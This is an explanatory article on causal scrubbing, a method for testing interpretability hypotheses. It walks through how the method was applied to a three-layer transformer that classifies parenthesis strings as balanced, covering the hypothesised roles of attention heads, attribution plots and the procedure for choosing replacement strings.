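# Causal scrubbing of a balanced-parentheses classifier: testing a hand-written algorithm against a small transformer

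## The task, the model and the two-test algorithm

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its answers. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it in 2022 and tried it on two networks, one of them a very small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote down the algorithm that this transformer seemed to follow. They then replaced its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) with activations from other strings, wherever the algorithm implied that this should not make the answers worse. If the answers did get worse, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. On their scale, the broad versions of the explanation recovered 88 to 93% of the original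 performance, and the most detailed combined version recovered 72%.

The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can read. Chan and colleagues thought that the field had no general way to measure how good such an explanation is, and that researchers made up new checks for each result. They deliberately chose a task that a simple algorithm can solve, because this makes it easier to reason about what the network computes, and because they wanted to separate finding a clear explanation from checking it. They thought this was a useful step towards understanding models that do complex things, but warned that large language models bring further difficulties.

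A string of parentheses is balanced if every `(` has its own later `)` and no `)` is left over. For example, `(())` and `()()` are balanced, but `())(` is not. A few lines of code can implement this rule correctly, but the network may classify strings in a different way. *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, arena-in-12-weeks' course page on a similar classifier, points out that a model can match every target while using a different internal method from the one its investigators expected.

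### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. Here, each parenthesis is one token. The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token's identity and its position in the sequence. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, which a series of layers then transforms. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024).

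The residual stream has one vector for each position in the sequence, and each component adds its output to that vector. A later component therefore reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote at that position. Interpretability researchers often rely on this, because they can replace one component's term in the sum with the same component's term from another string and leave the other terms unchanged.

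Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For a given position, the query, a head computes a score for every position from which it may read, the keys. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then forms a weighted average of vectors that it has computed from the residual stream at the key positions, and adds the result at the query position. Writing a(q,k) for the weight that query q gives to key k, and v_k for the vector from position k, the head adds

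Σ_k a(q,k) · v_k

to the residual stream at q. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over some stretch of parentheses, and v_k points one way for `(` and the opposite way for `)`. The average then encodes the proportion of open parentheses in that stretch, which turns out to be the quantity that matters in this study.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and a second linear map to the vector at that position, then adds the output to the vector. The nonlinearity lets it turn a graded quantity into a nearly yes-or-no signal, such as whether a proportion exceeds one half.

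Layer norm rescales a vector before a component uses it. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), a set of university course notes, defines the operation as subtracting the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, dividing by the square root of their variance plus a small constant, and then multiplying and shifting each entry by learned amounts. The parenthesis classifier uses the pre-norm arrangement, in which layer norm acts on the input to each sublayer and leaves the running sum unchanged. Another layer norm comes just before the final readout. It makes it harder to credit each head with a share of the answer, because a large term from one head changes the scale of all the others.

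The classifier's predictions are scored by cross-entropy loss. If the classifier gives a probability q that a string is balanced, the loss is −ln q when the string is balanced and −ln(1 − q) when it is not. The loss is about 0.69 when the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 when it gives 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. A network that is nearly always certain therefore has a large loss on each mistake.

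### The classifier and its training data

Chan and colleagues studied a network with three layers and two attention heads in each layer. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

Each input has a start marker at position 0, followed by up to 40 parentheses and an end marker. Padding tokens fill shorter sequences to the full length of 42, and a mask stops the attention heads from reading the padding. The two parentheses, the two markers and the padding token make up the five-token vocabulary. The classifier in the arena-in-12-weeks course, which may not be the same trained network, shows how small such a network can be. It has the same layout of layers and heads, with 56 numbers in the residual stream at each position and 56 neurons in each MLP.

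Most language models attend only to earlier positions because they are trained to predict the next token, but in this classifier a head at any position can attend to positions on both sides. The classifier's answer comes only from position 0, which holds the start marker, where a final layer norm and a linear layer read the residual stream. Since position 0 has no parenthesis, information about the string can reach it only through attention heads, and three of the six seem to carry most of it. Chan and colleagues suspect that their network works through the string from the right because the answer is read at the left end.

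The training set held 100,000 labelled strings. About 92% were random strings of even length. The rest were the empty string, strings of odd length, and tricky strings that had worked as adversarial examples against other models. A string of odd length is never balanced because it cannot contain as many `(` as `)`. Keeping the random strings even therefore prevents the model from classifying most of the data by odd length alone.

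The researchers had to add balanced strings to the random data to bring their share to about 26%, because few random strings are balanced. Of the 16 possible strings of length four, 2 are balanced. At length 40, about 12.5% of possible strings have equal numbers of the two parentheses, and only one in 21 of those is balanced, or roughly 0.6% of the total. If a fair coin decided each character and no balanced strings were added, a classifier that rejected every string of that length would be right more than 99% of the time.

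Chan and colleagues used only the random strings for their experiments. On these, the network has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. A classifier that always gave the right label a probability of 0.9997 would have the same loss. They say they left out the adversarial strings to make their work easier, since the network struggles on those strings and partial success is harder to explain. They add that training on random strings alone would have been cleaner, and that they would do so if they started again.

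Because of this choice, the study tries to explain only how this network gets such a low loss on random strings. An account could explain that well and still leave out what the network does with strings designed to fool it.

### Scanning from the right

Someone who checks a string by hand will usually go from left to right, adding one for each `(` and subtracting one for each `)`. The algorithm that Chan and colleagues attribute to the network is the mirror image. Start at the right-hand end with a nesting depth of zero. Moving left, add one for each `)` and subtract one for each `(`. They picture the result as an elevation profile that rises and falls across the string. Two tests then settle the matter:

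- The equal-count test passes if the depth is back at zero after the leftmost parenthesis, which happens exactly when the whole string has as many `(` as `)`.
- The horizon test passes if the depth never goes below zero on the way.

If both pass, the string is balanced. If either fails, it is not.

As the scan moves left, each `)` counts as unmatched until a `(` further to the left pairs with it, so the depth is the number of unmatched `)` so far. If the depth never drops below zero, every `(` has a later `)` to close it, and if the depth ends at zero, no `)` is left over. A string is balanced exactly when both conditions hold. Chan and colleagues call the algorithm natural and mention that Codex and GPT-3, OpenAI's coding and language models of the time, wrote something similar when prompted.

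The scan direction doesn't change whether the two-test algorithm classifies a string as balanced, but it can change the result of the horizon test alone. Arena-in-12-weeks notes that left-to-right and right-to-left checks can disagree when the counts of `(` and `)` are unequal. For `()))`, the running balance from the left is 1, 0, −1, −2, which goes below zero, while the depth from the right is 1, 2, 3, 2, which doesn't. When the counts are equal, the checks agree because the surplus of `(` in any left-hand part of the string equals the surplus of `)` in the rest. In this study, "fails the horizon test" always refers to a scan from the right.

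### From depth to proportions

A transformer of this kind does not move along a string one character at a time. Each layer handles all positions at once, and an attention head produces averages, not running totals. Chan and colleagues therefore restated the algorithm in terms of a proportion. For a string of n parentheses, p_i is the proportion of open parentheses in the part of the string from position i to the right-hand end. That part has m = n − i + 1 characters, and the depth at position i is

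d_i = m · (1 − 2p_i).

The depth is zero exactly when p_i is 0.5, positive when p_i is smaller, and negative when p_i is larger. Given i and n, we can compute either quantity from the other, but the two tests only need to compare p_i with 0.5. The equal-count test is p_1 = 0.5, and the horizon test is p_i ≤ 0.5 at every position. The horizon test at i is the same condition for position i alone.

By Chan and colleagues' own definition, the horizon test fails if the proportion of `(` is more than 0.5 at any point, because a surplus of `(` in a right-hand part of the string means that at least one of them is never closed. In one sentence of the original write-up, they mistakenly state that the test fails if the proportion is less than 0.5.

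Failures of the horizon test can be harder to detect from proportions than from a counter. On a counter, the smallest possible failure is always a depth of −1. In proportions, the same failure is a p_i of 0.5 + 1/(2m), which approaches the 0.5 threshold as the stretch length m grows. It is 0.667 when m = 3 but 0.513 when m = 39. A network that only approximates these proportions can therefore miss such a failure more easily on long stretches than on short ones.

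### Five strings put through the tests

The table gives the depth and the proportion at each step for five strings of length four. Both columns list the values from right to left along the string, so the first entry is for position 4 and the last is for position 1.

| String | Depth | p_4, p_3, p_2, p_1 | Equal count | Starts with `(` | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | pass | yes | pass |
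| `())(` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | pass | yes | fail |
| `)(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | pass | no | fail |
| `()))` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | fail | yes | pass |
| `((()` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | fail | yes | fail |

The string `(())` passes both tests. The string `())(` has equal counts but ends in `(`, so p_4 is 1 and it fails the horizon test at the first step of the scan, as does every string that ends in `(`. In `()))`, each `(` has a partner but two `)` are left over, so the string fails only the equal-count test. The string `((()` has too many `(` and fails both tests, because p_2 is already above 0.5 and p_1 is 3/4.

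The remaining string, `)(()`, has equal counts but fails the horizon test at position 2. It also starts with the wrong character, which is relevant to the second difference between the account of the network and the textbook algorithm.

### A check that logic does not require

Chan and colleagues found signs that the network separately detects whether the first parenthesis is open, in the same part of its circuitry that handles the equal-count test. They combined the two checks into the start-open-and-equal-count test, written "count(", which passes if the string has equal counts and begins with `(`. Of the five strings, `(())` and `())(` pass it and the other three fail. Under the full rule, a string is balanced if it passes this test and p_i ≤ 0.5 at every position.

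The extra condition can never change the verdict. Suppose a string of n parentheses starts with `)` and passes the equal-count test. It contains n/2 of each kind. Remove the first character, and the remaining n − 1 characters still contain all n/2 of the `(` but only n/2 − 1 of the `)`. Hence

p_2 = (n/2) / (n − 1) = n / (2(n − 1)),

which is greater than 0.5 for every even n. The horizon test fails at position 2. A string that starts with `)` must fail the equal-count test or the horizon test, and a programmer who already had both would gain nothing by adding a third.

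It is less clear why a trained network would check the first character separately anyway, and Chan and colleagues report the check without explaining it. The formula for p_2 suggests one possible reason. At n = 4 it gives 2/3, but at n = 40 it gives 20/39, or 0.513, the narrowest margin by which a string of that length can fail the horizon test. In some strings, such as a `)` followed by a `(` and then 38 balanced characters, the failure shows only at position 2. A network that works with imprecise averages could easily miss that failure, but it could read the first character directly. This is a conjecture from the arithmetic, and supporting it would require an experiment on the network.

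The difference between the two versions matters when testing the explanation, though. The strings `())(` and `)(()` both pass the equal-count test. If a head computes only that test, exchanging its outputs on the two strings should not raise the loss. If it computes the start-open-and-equal-count test, its output should count towards "balanced" on `())(` and towards "unbalanced" on `)(()`, so the exchange should raise the loss.

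## What the weights and activations showed before any test

Before using causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues had analyzed the network in unpublished work and formed an informal account of which component does which part of the two-test algorithm. They based this account on attention patterns, weights, and estimates of how much individual heads influence the answer.

### The proposed division of labour

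The account has four steps:

1. Head 0.0 computes p_i at every position i and writes it into the residual stream there, along one particular direction.
2. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 turn p_i into pass-or-fail results. At position 1 they compute the start-open-and-equal-count test, and at every position they compute the horizon test for that position.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the start-open-and-equal-count result from position 1 to position 0, where the classifier reads its answer.
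4. Head 2.1 checks that the horizon test passed at all positions and writes the outcome to position 0.

Position 1 is the natural place for the counting step because the equal-count test depends on p_1. The vector at position 1 also encodes the first parenthesis before any head has acted, so an MLP there can check the count and the first character together.

Within each layer, attention comes before the MLP, so head 1.0 can copy only what layer 0 has produced, while head 2.0 can also use the output of the layer 1 MLP. If both heads carry the count result, some usable version of it must exist by the end of layer 0.

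Head 2.1's task is harder than that of the two copying heads, because a single failure at any position makes the string unbalanced. According to Chan and colleagues, the head's attention concentrates on the positions that fail, and these push its output towards "unbalanced". If it averaged evenly over 40 positions, one failure would contribute only a fortieth of the total.

The account includes no role for heads 0.1 and 1.1 or the layer 2 MLP. The attribution results below suggest that this may be a mistake, at least for head 1.1.

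### Where head 0.0 attends

The first step has the most detailed evidence. Head 0.0 is in layer 0, where the residual stream holds only each token and its position because no earlier layer has written to it. The head's attention scores therefore depend only on the query and key tokens and their positions.

Chan and colleagues found that when the query is `(`, switching the key between `(` and `)` hardly changes the attention score, whatever the query and key positions. The attention weights at such a query therefore depend only on the query's position and the string's length.

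A head that computes the proportion of open parentheses must give each `(` and each `)` equal weight. If each `(` received twice the weight of each `)`, the head would put two thirds of its attention on open parentheses in a stretch with equal numbers of the two. Its output would then match what equal weighting gives for a stretch with twice as many `(` as `)`.

To a first approximation, a query at position q spreads its attention evenly over position q and everything to its right, which is the part of the string that p_q describes. Researchers call this pattern upper triangular because, in a grid with one row for each query and one column for each key, the attention weight lies on and above the diagonal.

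The head also gives some weight to positions before the query, spread fairly evenly, and the adjusted proportion in a later experiment accounts for this. Chan and colleagues expect that other irregularities in the pattern partly explain the network's occasional mistakes. The head also gives some attention to the start and end markers, but leaving them out of the calculation does not noticeably change its output.

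### What head 0.0 writes

The attention weights determine how much each position contributes. The head's other weight matrices determine what it contributes. For token t at position i, the vector that enters the weighted average is

h_(t,i) = W_O (W_V · LN(e_(t,i)) + β),

where e_(t,i) is the starting vector for that token and position, LN is the layer norm, W_V and β produce the head's value vector, and W_O maps it back into the residual stream. Anyone with the trained weights can compute this vector for both parentheses at every position without running the network on a single string.

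Chan and colleagues compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They averaged the vectors for `(` over all positions to get h_open, and did the same for `)` to get h_close. Every `(` vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994 with h_open, and every `)` vector had one of at least 0.995 with h_close. The cosine similarity between h_open and h_close was −0.995.

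Each vector lies within about 6 degrees of its class average, and the two averages are about 174 degrees apart. The starting vectors encode position as well as token, so the head's matrices must remove almost all the positional information from the direction of its output. That direction then encodes little more than a plus or minus sign for each parenthesis.

### From a weighted average to φ(p)

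These two findings are enough to predict the head's output at an open-parenthesis query. Assume that the attention pattern is perfectly upper triangular. The query at position i then gives weight 1/m to each of the m positions from i to the end. A share p_i of that weight falls on open parentheses and the remaining 1 − p_i on closed ones, so the head's output is approximately

p_i · h_open + (1 − p_i) · h_close.

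We can rewrite this, without any further approximation, as a midpoint plus a term that varies with p_i:

(h_open + h_close)/2 + (2p_i − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2.

If h_open and h_close were exact opposites of equal length, the midpoint would be zero. Chan and colleagues drop it and keep the second term:

φ(p) = (2p − 1)(h_open − h_close)/2.

A cosine similarity near −1 shows only that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. If their lengths differ, their midpoint is not zero. But that midpoint would be the same for every string, so it could shift the output without carrying any information about p. The part that varies between strings lies along a single direction, and φ gives the position along it.

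| Proportion p | φ(p) | Stretch from i to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −(h_open − h_close)/2 | only `)` |
| 0.5 | 0 | equal numbers |
| 1 | (h_open − h_close)/2 | only `(` |

The equal-count test passes when φ(p_1) is zero, and the horizon test fails wherever φ(p_i) points along h_open − h_close, the "too many open" direction. For `)(()` at position 2, the stretch is `(()`, so p_2 is 2/3 and φ(p_2) points in that direction with a third of its maximum length.

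φ is small when a long string narrowly fails a test. At length 40, the closest miss on the equal-count test has 21 parentheses of one kind and 19 of the other, and φ(p_1) is a twentieth of its maximum length. The narrowest failure on the horizon test is a surplus of one `(` in a stretch of 39, where φ is 1/39 of its maximum length. The later components have to distinguish these small values from zero.

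The derivation assumes an idealised attention pattern, and it shows only what head 0.0 makes available to the rest of the network, which later components may not use. A later scrubbing experiment tests φ directly at the position where it matters for the count.

### Why open-parenthesis positions are enough for the horizon test

The analysis covers only queries at `(`. When the query is `)`, the attention may depend on whether each key is `(` or `)`, and the head's output may then track p_i poorly. This looks like a serious gap, since about half the positions in a random string are `)`.

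Applying the horizon test only at `(` positions is enough to detect any failure. In the scan from the right, the test first fails when the depth goes from 0 to −1. Only a `(` can lower the depth, so the first failure always falls on a `(`.

In the strings from the earlier table, the first failure from the right is on a `(`, at position 4 in `())(` and at position 2 in both `)(()` and `((()`. A `)` can also sit below the horizon. In `)((`, the depths from the right are −1, −2 and −1, and the last belongs to the `)`, but the string has already failed at both `(` characters.

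The analysis of `(` queries does not explain how the network avoids false alarms. If head 0.0 wrote a misleadingly high value at some `)` in a balanced string, head 2.1 might pick it up as a failure. The MLP at that position could ignore the value, since the residual stream there also encodes that the token is a `)`. The network is 99.99% accurate, so false alarms must rarely decide the answer.

The equal-count test has a similar gap at position 1. If the string begins with `(`, the derivation applies and the head writes a good approximation of p_1. If it begins with `)`, p_1 may be inaccurate, but the string is unbalanced whatever its count, so a network that checks the first character separately doesn't need an accurate p_1. This may be another reason why the network learned the first-character check even though it is logically redundant, but nobody has tested this on the network.

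### From a proportion to a pass or a fail

The account of the second step, the MLPs, is much less specific. Chan and colleagues propose that the MLPs in layers 0 and 1 convert p_i into yes-or-no features, but they leave claims about individual neurons to future work.

It is easy to see that an MLP could do this. Suppose its nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, as in the classifier of arena-in-12-weeks. Write x for 2p − 1, the coordinate that head 0.0 supplies. Two neurons can compute

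max(0, 100x) − max(0, 100x − 1),

which is 0 when x is zero or negative and 1 when x is at least 0.01. The smallest possible horizon failure in a string of up to 40 parentheses has x = 1/39, or about 0.026, so this expression would catch every one. The equal-count test needs a second pair of neurons for negative x, because too many `)` is also a failure.

We chose the weights of these neurons by hand as an illustration. They show that a small MLP can do this step if the values of p_i are exact. The real values from head 0.0 contain errors, and a threshold this sharp would sometimes turn a small error into a false failure. A trained network has to trade off missing narrow failures against rejecting balanced strings.

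### Measuring the influence of the final heads

For the last two steps, Chan and colleagues looked at what heads 2.0 and 2.1 contribute to the answer. If the account is right, the output of head 2.0 at position 0 should favour "balanced" when a string passes the start-open-and-equal-count test and "unbalanced" when it fails. The output of head 2.1 at that position should do the same for the horizon test.

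Because of the final layer norm, measuring one head's influence is not quite as simple as reading off its term in the residual stream. To deal with this, the researchers split the vector at position 0 into x, the output of the head under study, and y, the sum of everything else. The network's output is then f(x + y), where f stands for the final layer norm and linear layer. The head's attribution score is

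E_y′ [ f(x + y′) ],

where y′ is the sum of the other terms on a randomly chosen string from the dataset, and E means the average over many such choices.

They kept the head's output from the string of interest, combined it with the remainder from other strings and averaged the results. Methods that replace the layer norm with a linear approximation gave similar scores.

They then plotted each random string as a point, with head 2.0's score on the horizontal axis and head 2.1's on the vertical axis. Positive scores count towards "balanced" and negative scores towards "unbalanced". If each head performed its own test perfectly and independently, the points would form four clusters, one in each corner. The example strings in this table are the short ones used earlier.

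| Group | Example | Expected corner | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | `(())` | top right | as expected |
| Fails only start-open-and-equal-count | `()))` | top left | as expected |
| Fails only the horizon test | `())(` | bottom right | head 2.0 favours "unbalanced" for about half |
| Fails both | `((()` | bottom left | head 2.1 sometimes favours "balanced" |

The plot also provides evidence for the separate check on the first character. When Chan and colleagues coloured the points by the plain equal-count test, head 2.0 had negative scores on many strings that passed, and these strings started with `)`. Colouring by the start-open-and-equal-count test removed that discrepancy. The results for head 1.0 were similar.

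### The two mismatches

Strings such as `())(` begin with `(` and have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. If head 2.0 carried only the result of a test for these two properties, its output should favour "balanced" on all such strings. It favours "unbalanced" on about half of them, so the head must also use other information.

Chan and colleagues report initial evidence that head 1.1 can recognise some horizon failures and write this information at position 1. Head 2.0 reads from position 1, so it could carry the information to position 0 along with the count result. If so, part of the horizon test runs through head 1.1, which the account leaves out.

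The second mismatch is that head 2.1 does not give a clear signal on some strings that fail both tests. Many of these strings end in `(`, so p_i is 1 at the last position and the horizon test fails at the first step of the scan, which should make the failure easy to detect.

The likely cause is that head 0.0 also attends to positions before the query. At the last position, the stretch to the end of the string is a single character, while up to 39 other parentheses lie to the left. These strings often have many more `)` than `(`, so most of the head's attention at the last position falls on `)`, and its output there resembles the output for a stretch that passes. The idealised φ assumes no attention to the left, so it gives the wrong value in this situation.

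Neither mismatch has to cause wrong answers. A string that fails only the horizon test is still unbalanced, so it helps if head 2.0 also pushes the classifier toward "unbalanced". A string with far too many `)` fails the equal-count test, so head 2.0 can detect it even if head 2.1 doesn't. But an account that assigns one test to each head is wrong about both heads on some strings. Arena-in-12-weeks also reports overlapping roles for heads 2.0 and 2.1 in its own classifier.

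### How much the plot can tell us

The groups in the plot differ greatly in size. Among random strings of length 40, where each character is equally likely to be an open or a close parenthesis, about 12.5% have equal counts, and by a standard result on random walks the same share passes the horizon test. After accounting for overlaps, about 82% of the unbalanced strings fail both of the tests in the plot, 12% fail only the start-open-and-equal-count test, and 6% fail only the horizon test. The strings in the study varied in length, so its exact shares will differ, but Chan and colleagues also note that few of their strings pass the first test and fail the second.

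The two tests give the same result on every balanced string and on four fifths of the unbalanced ones, so a head that computed either test, or one of many rough substitutes, would fit most of the points. The evidence that the heads differ comes from the two smaller groups. The group that fails only the start-open-and-equal-count test supports the account well, because head 2.0 separates those strings from balanced ones and head 2.1 does not. In the smallest group, which fails only the horizon test, the account is wrong about head 2.0 half the time.

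The researchers recomputed the readout with each head's actual output, so the attribution score shows roughly how much that output contributes to the classifier's output at the last step of the computation, but not what caused it. A head that scores high on strings that pass a test could be receiving the result of that test, or it could equally be receiving some other feature that usually accompanies it. Arena-in-12-weeks classes direct attribution and fits between activations and proposed quantities as correlational for this kind of reason.

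Head 0.0 writes something close to p_i, a small MLP could threshold it, and the final heads behave much as they would if they received the result. Each step is plausible, and together they could solve the task, but this does not show that the network relies on them to get its low loss. To show that, researchers have to change an internal activation and see whether the output responds as the account predicts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a general shift from visualising attention heads to intervening on them, because interventions can establish causal relationships.

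Researchers already commonly used interventions in 2022, alongside other kinds of evidence. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work on induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, as an example of the field's one-off checks. That work gave six separate lines of evidence for the heads' role in language models, including mechanistic plausibility. Readers must understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, then judge for themselves how convincing such evidence is.

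The usual intervention, ablation, replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average value. Chan and colleagues point out that ablation works well for finding out whether a component matters, but generally not for finding out what information it processes. If ablating head 2.0 ruined the classifier's accuracy, we would know that the network depends on the head, but not whether the head carries the result of the start-open-and-equal-count test or something that agrees with it on most strings.

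## How causal scrubbing turns the algorithm into a test with a score

Causal scrubbing tests what information a head carries by exchanging its outputs on strings that an explanation treats as equivalent. For example, under an explanation in which head 2.0 carries only the equal-count result, its outputs on `(())` and `()()` can be exchanged. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these exchanges as the explanation permits, all in the same run, and measures the resulting loss.

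Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the public write-up of the method, compares the developers' goal to property-based testing, in which software automatically checks that a program satisfies a stated rule on many inputs. They wanted the explanation itself to determine the tests.

### The three parts of a formal hypothesis

The four-step account of the network is too loose to determine which exchanges should be harmless. Chan and colleagues therefore restate such accounts as formal hypotheses, written (G, I, c):

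- G is the model drawn as a computational graph, in which nodes are computations and arrows show which results feed into which.
- I is the interpretation, a smaller graph that a person can read. Its nodes compute features of the string, such as whether it passes the equal-count test.
- c is a map that pairs each node of I with the node of G that supposedly does its work.

A hypothesis explains the average value of a function over a dataset. Here, the function runs the network on a string and returns the loss on the string's true label.

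G must compute exactly what the model computes on every string in the dataset, but researchers can choose how to divide the computation. They can merge several components into one node, duplicate a component, or split an output into terms that sum to it. The residual stream at position 0 is a sum, so for their first hypothesis, 1a, Chan and colleagues divide the whole network into five computations: heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, one node for all the other terms in the sum, and the final readout. The node for head 2.0 includes everything in layers 0 and 1 that feeds into that head.

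| Node of I | Node of G |
|---|---|
| Does the string pass the equal-count test? | Head 1.0's output at position 0 |
| Does the string pass the equal-count test? (second copy) | Head 2.0's output at position 0 |
| Does the string pass the horizon test? | Head 2.1's output at position 0 |
| Do both tests pass? | Final layer norm and linear layer |
| (none) | All other terms at position 0 |

Hypothesis 1a uses the equal-count test without the check on the first character. It covers only the direct route from each head to the final layer norm, so it leaves out any influence that head 1.0 has through the components of layer 2.

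The map c must pair different nodes of I with different nodes of G. The equal-count test therefore appears twice in the table. Wherever an arrow joins two nodes of I, an arrow must also join their counterparts in G. The researchers could have merged heads 1.0 and 2.0 into one node of G, but then both heads would always have received the same replacement string. Keeping them separate allows more combinations of strings, which makes the test stricter.

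The map doesn't specify how activations encode features, so 1a makes no assumption about which direction in the residual stream represents a pass. Causal scrubbing tests only whether strings that give the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at the corresponding node of G. Researchers who want to test a particular encoding can write it into G. For example, they can rewrite head 0.0's output as the sum of the predicted value φ(p) and a residual, and the hypothesis can then treat the residual as unimportant.

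As the developers note in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, this freedom to rewrite G would even allow a lookup table of the network's outputs, which explains nothing about how the network produces them. They intend the method to check a given explanation and do not expect it to rule out uninformative ones.

### A separate string for each path

In an ordinary run, the network processes one string, and every later component reads the same output from head 0.0. To test 1a, researchers need heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 to work from different strings in the same run.

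They do this by rewriting G as a tree, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copies of the components along it. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a four-node graph in a comparison of methods for testing explanations. The input A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and the output D takes its inputs from B and C. Three paths lead from A to D: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. In the original graph, no set of replacements can make D depend on three different strings, because D receives only two values. The tree has a separate copy of B for each path through it, so each of the three paths can start from its own string.

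If every copy of the input holds the same string, the tree gives the same output as the original network. In the parenthesis classifier, one copy of head 1.0 sends its output straight to the final readout, while another contributes to the input of head 2.0. During a scrubbed run, these two copies can process different strings, so the tree's output can differ from the original network's.

A recursive procedure can follow the paths one at a time, so software does not need to build the whole tree. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the size of I, as Redwood Research acknowledged in reply to a reader. Each run combines activations from four strings under hypothesis 1a, and from up to 51 under the most detailed combined hypothesis.

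### Choosing the strings

Each run begins with a reference input, a random string from the dataset that supplies the true label for scoring. The network does not process this string. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing replacement strings along the way:

```
ONE RUN:
    pick a random reference string from the dataset
    answer = SCRUB(output node of I, reference string)
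    return the loss of answer on the reference string's true label

SCRUB(node n of I, string x):
    g = the node of G that c pairs with n
    if g is the input node:
        return x
    pick one random string r from the dataset
    for each node a that feeds into g:
        if c pairs a with a node m that feeds into n:
            pick a random string y that has the same value as x at m
            activation of a = SCRUB(m, y)
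        else:
            activation of a = its value when the model runs on r
    return the result of g on these activations
```

The string y has to agree with x, the string chosen one step closer to the output, but only on the feature at m. If the hypothesis also describes where head 1.0 gets its information, the string for head 0.0 must agree with the string for head 1.0 on the relevant feature but can differ in every other way.

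Agreement has to be exact, so the procedure will not swap in a string with a nearly equal value. Exact matches are easy to find for yes-or-no features in a dataset of 100,000 strings, since each answer usually has thousands of examples, but harder to find for continuous features. Redwood Research also gives an example from web text, where perhaps only one document has a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at the next three. To test a hypothesis about that feature, the procedure would have no other document to swap in.

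All the unimportant inputs to one node share the string r. If each had its own string, the result would depend on arbitrary choices in drawing G, such as whether an attention layer is one node or a separate node for each head. The developers also think the inputs to a component should keep some of their usual correlations, though they are not sure which ones matter. By default, unimportant inputs to different nodes get different random strings.

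*Causal scrubbing* proves in its appendix that every string chosen this way follows the same distribution as the dataset. This is because if a third of the dataset passes the equal-count test, then a third of the reference inputs pass it, and a third of the strings drawn for head 1.0 come from the passing group. Within each group, every string is equally likely. Over many runs, each head therefore receives the usual mix of strings, and scrubbing changes only how the strings in different branches relate to one another. A second proof shows that these relations are as random as possible, given that the inputs to each node of I keep their normal joint distribution.

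### One run of hypothesis 1a

Suppose the reference input is `(())`, which passes both tests. Hypothesis 1a then permits the following choice of strings.

| Role in the run | String | Requirement | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the true label | `(())` | none (reference input) | yes |
| Input for head 1.0 | `()()` | passes the equal-count test | yes |
| Input for head 2.0 | `)(()` | passes the equal-count test | no |
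| Input for head 2.1 | `()))` | passes the horizon test | no |
| Input for all other terms | `((()` | none | no |

The researchers run the network on each of the last four strings. They take head 1.0's output at position 0 from the first run, head 2.0's from the second, head 2.1's from the third, and everything else at that position from the fourth. They add these terms, apply the final layer norm and linear layer, and score the answer against the reference input's label, which is "balanced".

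Three of the four strings that the network processes are unbalanced, but 1a still predicts that the network will confidently answer "balanced". Under 1a, heads 1.0 and 2.0 transmit only that their strings have equal counts, and head 2.1 transmits only that its string passes the horizon test.

The string `)(()` is allowed for head 2.0 because 1a doesn't depend on the first character, but it will raise the loss if the head's output does. Such strings are common enough to affect the average loss. At length 40, with 26% balanced strings and the rest generated by fair coin flips, about 13% of the strings that pass the equal-count test start with `)`. Causal scrubbing draws the strings for heads 1.0 and 2.0 independently, so at least one head would get such a string in about a quarter of the runs with a balanced reference.

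The string used for the other terms can also reveal a mistake. About 74% of the strings in the dataset are unbalanced, so if head 1.1 or one of the MLPs sends useful information directly to the final readout, that information will usually come from an unbalanced string, whatever the reference string is.

If the reference is instead the unbalanced string `())(`, its counts are still equal, so heads 1.0 and 2.0 again receive strings that pass the equal-count test. These strings may well be balanced. Head 2.1 must receive a string that fails the horizon test, and the scrubbed model should then output "unbalanced" because of head 2.1 alone.

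In all these runs, the replacements leave the values in I unchanged, and the researchers check whether the network's performance stays the same. Atticus Geiger and his collaborators had earlier developed a related method, interchange interventions, in which researchers make matching replacements in the network and the interpretation and compare the outputs. Jenner and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as using the same basic operation with a narrower choice of replacements, but on a tree that allows more strings to mix. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places causal scrubbing within a general theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a complex one.

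### Why the replacements come from other strings

Unlike zero or mean ablation, a replacement from another string can keep one feature the same and change everything else.

Even for components that a hypothesis treats as unimportant, Chan and colleagues prefer to replace the activations with those from a random string. They argue that interpretability researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no relevant information about the particular string, although the network may still depend on their general range. Random replacement tests this directly, because over many runs the component still produces its usual variety of outputs, but they no longer have any connection to the correct answer. Replacing the activations with enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the network ignores them completely, and few components would pass.

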